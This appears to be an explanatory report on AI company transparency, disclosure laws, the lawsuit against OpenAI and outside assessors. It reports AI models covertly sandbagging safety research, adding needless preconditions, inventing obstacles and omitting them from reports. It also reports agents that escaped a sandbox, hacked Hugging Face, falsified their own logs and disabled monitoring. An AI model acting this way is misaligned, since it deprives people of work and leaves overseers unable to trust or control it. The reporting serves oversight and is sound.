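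The seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged roughly 54 points, while six important companies that submitted nothing averaged about 25. For those six, the researchers searched public documents themselves with help from an AI agent. They had approached 23 companies, and the seven that submitted reports were half as many as in 2024. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this sort of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

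Part of that gap comes from the method, because a company that submits a report can point to answers that outsiders would miss or publish them there for the first time. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators this way, which accounts for much of that year's improvement. Selection probably explains some of the rest, since a company that would score poorly has less reason to take part. Anthropic is a partial exception because it submitted no report but satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, as well as some others.

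Average scores rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, but the 2024 and 2025 scores measure different things. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 36 were adapted from older ones, often to make them stricter, and 55 were new. For example, a company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were also new to the index, and all three scored below average. Without them the 2025 average would be about 46, so they account for around 5 points of the 17-point drop.

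Some of the decline is still real. Fewer companies described the stages and aims of training than before, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing figures it used to disclose. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because it did not submit a report this time. But Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 points, while Amazon lost only 2 under the same new rules. These scores describe the flagship models of spring 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are a poor guide to how much any one company publishes now.

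### What a safety framework promises

OpenAI's safety framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines "High" and "Critical" levels for each. One sign of the Critical level in cybersecurity is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems from start to finish when given only a general aim. OpenAI judges this from benchmarks and expert assessments, so the result depends heavily on what it counts as new or well defended.

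Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated Critical, the highest level, can still be released. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026 and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much these frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found across the 12.

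| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low overall scores are open to challenge. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, and the standard they applied comes from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. They also accept that a young industry will score badly against industries with decades of practice. The last column of the table is harder to dismiss because it is based only on commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for new science.

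Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most scored close to zero for promising to look for unidentified dangers. They tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

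Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need a record of changes to tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes such a record, which lists new thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and changes to what the company may redact and how it reviews these reports.

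All these scores measure written promises, so a company gets credit for promising to search for unknown dangers whether or not it does, and no credit for a search its framework does not mention. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a commitment to secure their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment, so outsiders could not check whether they were. A written promise is still useful because it gives staff, journalists and, in some places, regulators something to compare with what the company does.

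### OpenAI's report on its own model

Companies sometimes publish damaging findings that appear in neither kind of document. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured and that appeared while staff were using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and extra monitoring, and then restored limited access.

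OpenAI went further on 4 November 2026 with a report on "covert underperformance" by GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* ("OpenAI reveals abnormal behaviour in GPT-6 Astra"), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that staff had noticed Astra adding needless preconditions to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

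To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. The two versions differed only in the comments, the documentation and the names used in the code, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist in the capability version and 10% in the safety version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed almost the same on both.

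Removing open refusals narrowed the six-point gap only to 5 points. The gap was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs in which Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to secretly withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In records of everyday work by OpenAI's staff, Astra explicitly decided to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of ordinary capability tasks. In one case, it left a grading model's reasoning out of the data it had been asked to export and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

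The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards some outputs over others. OpenAI found that one automated grader sometimes rated secret underperformance above either open refusal or full effort, but could not establish that this caused the gap. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports that explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi praises OpenAI for publishing but finds the result more worrying, arguing that silently sabotaging safety research is perhaps the most misaligned thing a model could do, because a misaligned model could then help to produce a misaligned successor.

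OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its flagship product, so the basic finding is credible. Outsiders can also write similar pairs of tasks and try them on the public version of Astra. They can't check the internal records or training experiments that the most reassuring part of the report depends on. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for instance to hide its abilities, but it looked for that evidence in the model's written reasoning. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI had conceded in Astra's system card that it probably couldn't catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

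OpenAI also chose when to publish. Staff first reported the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the company launched Astra. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that at the launch OpenAI praised the model's safety in using computers and warned that it sometimes tried to evade human monitoring. Around the same time, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. Anyone who followed Williams therefore knew of the suspicion about two months before the company published its measurements.

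Outsiders can't tell how many comparable findings OpenAI or its competitors have not published. A company that publishes one damaging result may be unusually honest or may have had unusually bad results, and readers can't tell which from that result alone. Publishing it can, however, make later silence more conspicuous. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the company acknowledged that both new models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

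## Laws that require disclosure and how they are enforced

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers and to report more of it to the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules have applied since August 2025.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

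Nearly everything in the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would fall outside the definition. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

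A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal use. But the company chooses the thresholds and how it will respond when a model reaches them, so it can satisfy the law by following a lax framework. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which at least stops it from weakening a promise without telling the public.

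Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report needs only simple items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend under this rule, because making a model available to outsiders counts as releasing it unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report doesn't have to cover training data, computing power or energy use.

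The public gets much less information about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set themselves. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to read them.

When something goes wrong, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

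- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

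This list leaves a large gap because losing control of a model is not reportable in itself. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If the attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, OpenAI had to report it only if the agents' conduct fitted the last category, and lawyers could dispute what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

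Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The company initially decides what to redact, but an investigator who later obtains the full version can check whether it did so honestly.

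The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but not face this penalty. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company, though a public finding that the company had lied about safety might.

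California may revise the law soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the thresholds every year from 2027. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom also convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### The European Union and New York

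The European Union's AI Act covers more models than SB 53 and gives officials more power over them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, such as the one OpenAI filled in for Astra, and adopt a copyright policy. It must also keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need to use it properly. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

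Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries of these only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The cybersecurity deadline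 applies even if no one is hurt, so it covers incidents that can fall outside SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show its compliance in some other way.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect a model or order its withdrawal.

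New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53 but is now similar to it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and adopt much of California's approach. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

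| Law | Sent to the public | Sent only to officials | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training content, and some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Technical documentation on request, full frameworks and model reports from signatories, and incident reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
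| RAISE Act | Safety framework and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

The American laws give the public more information about safety than the European law does, but European officials can find out more than American officials can. A journalist checking whether a company kept its promises would therefore do better to start with the documents published in California.

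### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has used those documents to allege that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers.

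OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, but as the Midas Project points out, that framework has no category for loss of control.

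OpenAI's answer explains the new document's origin better than it explains the missing tiers. Signatories to the European code must assess the same four dangers, so OpenAI may well have written the framework to satisfy several regulators. Under SB 53, however, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own rule, and if it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the results.

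OpenAI's best defence is probably that its system cards contain the substance of an assessment without assigning a tier. Astra's card has a long chapter on monitorability, which bears directly on whether people could lose control of the model. A court might accept that chapter as a summary of an assessment. For readers, though, it would be a weak substitute for a tier, because they can't learn from a discussion of test results which safeguards the company has promised to apply.

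In February, the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI disputed that claim too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The nonprofit can't take either dispute to court under the law, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI that autumn, but mainly under older laws. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing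 information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

In the state's view, the cooperation did not last. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

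IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

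The title page of the complaint cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, and neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a plaintiff can base an unfair-competition claim on the violation of another law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the SB 53 offence of disregarding a published framework.

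Bonta's choice of older laws fits the remedies he wants. SB 53 lets him seek a penalty when a company fails to make a required disclosure, but it doesn't tell companies how to build a secure test environment. He is asking the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

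The fines may matter less. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would owe a combined $400,000. The sum could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases.

#### Which statements the state calls misleading

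Bonta's deception case is based on what OpenAI told customers and the public about its precautions. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company repeatedly said that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. It also allegedly assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

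The state replies that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while experimenting and then, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

The monitoring claim looks like the state's strongest. Whether a safeguard was "appropriate" is partly a matter of opinion, but a company that learns of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim will struggle to show that it was watching constantly. OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A court will still need to determine what OpenAI promised, when, and whether the promise covered experimental as well as released models.

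Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this report in the lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta is objecting to the gap between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct, not to its later disclosures, but a cautious company could conclude that it is safer to publish fewer assurances and disclose less about its conduct.

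#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading AI labs have found. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. It is a better defense against the nuisance claim than against the claim about misleading statements, because similar accidents at competitors don't make OpenAI's assurances more accurate. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

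The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI told investigators. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The two accounts of the briefings could both be accurate, since OpenAI could have met with Bonta's office several times and still handed over few documents.

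According to NPR, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The disclosure rules had not brought this to light. The company reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how many were trivial.

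Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened, much as litigation eventually opened the tobacco companies' files. A settlement could prevent that. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

### Congress and the attempts to override state law

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general disclosure law for frontier developers or a law overriding the states' rules, though members have proposed both. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials would learn far more than they do under SB 53, but the public would learn little. An earlier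 House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers publish about their training data and models, but it lapsed without a vote.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises instead. In late September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement of principles at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. The statement isn't binding. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack, but Myrow notes that these investigations can take years.

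Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to block them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That November, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposing it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress*, 2025), and Congress left it out. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

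Supporters of a single national law reasonably complain about duplication, since a developer may soon have to report the same incident to California, New York and the EU on three different deadlines. California's SB 53 partly addresses this. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state can let companies comply with those instead. A federal law that overrode the state rules without replacing them would end the duplication, but it would also end the state reporting requirements.

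Companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the Constitution. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic complied, but xAI sued. The company considers the law a taking of its trade secrets and compelled speech, according to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI. A court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. In July 2026, Attorney General Bonta told the appeals court that AB 2013 requires only factual information that helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

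That argument would be harder to make for SB 53, because assessing whether a model could help kill more than 50 people takes judgement as well as facts. California's best reply is probably that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own method and requires it only to report what it found.

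## Outside assessors inside the companies

SB 53 does not give California the power to inspect AI models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside assessors do some of this inspection, on terms the companies negotiated with each assessor.

To check a company's account, an assessor needs to use the model, including versions the public never gets, and read the logs of what it has done. Logs are hard to interpret without the staff who collected them, so the assessor must also be able to question them. Assessors also need time to notice what is missing and ask for it. Anthropic published its own list of requirements in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that assessors should understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should also not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The list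 also includes access to information about how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR, the nonprofit that has done most of this work, also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The interviews need to be private because few engineers will contradict their employer in front of a manager, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissals of three safety staff.

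Companies had accepted parts of this before the summer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' unedited reasoning.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

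OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

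The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. California's lawsuit is largely about those safeguards, so the inquiry can't settle much of that dispute.

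The original plan was a single two-day visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected, and got about 200 more when they asked for broader data. They told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how much was missing. On 3 August they proposed a wider set, but OpenAI said it would take substantial extra time to assemble.

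On the second visit, the researchers measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale, estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the researchers back. It then gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, and they could link 99 out of 100 sampled messages to an agent in that set.

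The fuller data changed the findings, because the researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this.

The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer would grade their work. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the researchers found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. All the cases the researchers found were small tests.

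Most transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. METR acknowledges that these assistants made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it can't rule out that they lied. More access would not have removed this weakness in the conclusions. The researchers also couldn't run experiments on the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from it too.

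OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype, along with technical details such as how often the agents' computing environments reset. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions the public version describes.

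METR also admits that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can allow for a redaction they know about much more easily than for a sentence that was softened.

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, with a law to guarantee both if necessary. The criticism is fair on scope, because although OpenAI eventually shared a great deal of data, a crash investigator would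 also ask why the safeguards failed.

### The promises to embed assessors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to embed outside assessors in the company, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that day by pledging that OpenAI would too, with the same employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi). *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that embedded assessors work inside the company, so they can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about it. Later that month, both companies signed the White House statement, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

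Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

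These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It plans three tiers of access, and METR is the only assessor in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

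OpenAI had already tried a more tightly controlled arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its internal system for monitoring agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions by OpenAI that the assessors could not disclose. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this.

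On 16 November OpenAI signed contracts with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi approves of the choice but argues that this access falls short of what Altman promised. An assessor with employee-level access can look around and follow a suspicion, while one who gets material according to need has to persuade the company that the need exists.

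Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company a say over facts that may not be written down anywhere. Learning such facts is a large part of the reason for talking to staff.

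| Arrangement in 2026 | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face inquiry, July–August | Three people for six days | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | Detailed report; OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether this mattered |
| OpenAI: monitoring pilot, July–August | Two people for three weeks, accompanied on site | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
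| Anthropic: METR, from October | Six people | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
| OpenAI: Apollo, from November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

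### Why Anthropic withholds architecture

Boero reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture, or basic design, because assessors may also work for other companies. METR signed with OpenAI a month after Anthropic announced its own agreement with METR. The METR team at Anthropic has accepted binding agreements and works separately from METR's other staff, but its members will still remember any good ideas they see there.

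The restriction probably matters little when an assessor wants to know whether a model deceived someone, since the logs are better evidence of that than the design. It could matter more when an assessor wants to know how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, because a new design might let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Secrecy about research has already limited what METR can tell the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.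 Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where they might have disagreed with it.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under older terms, in which case later reports should show whether the new ones make a difference.

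METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who chooses the assessors, and who pays them

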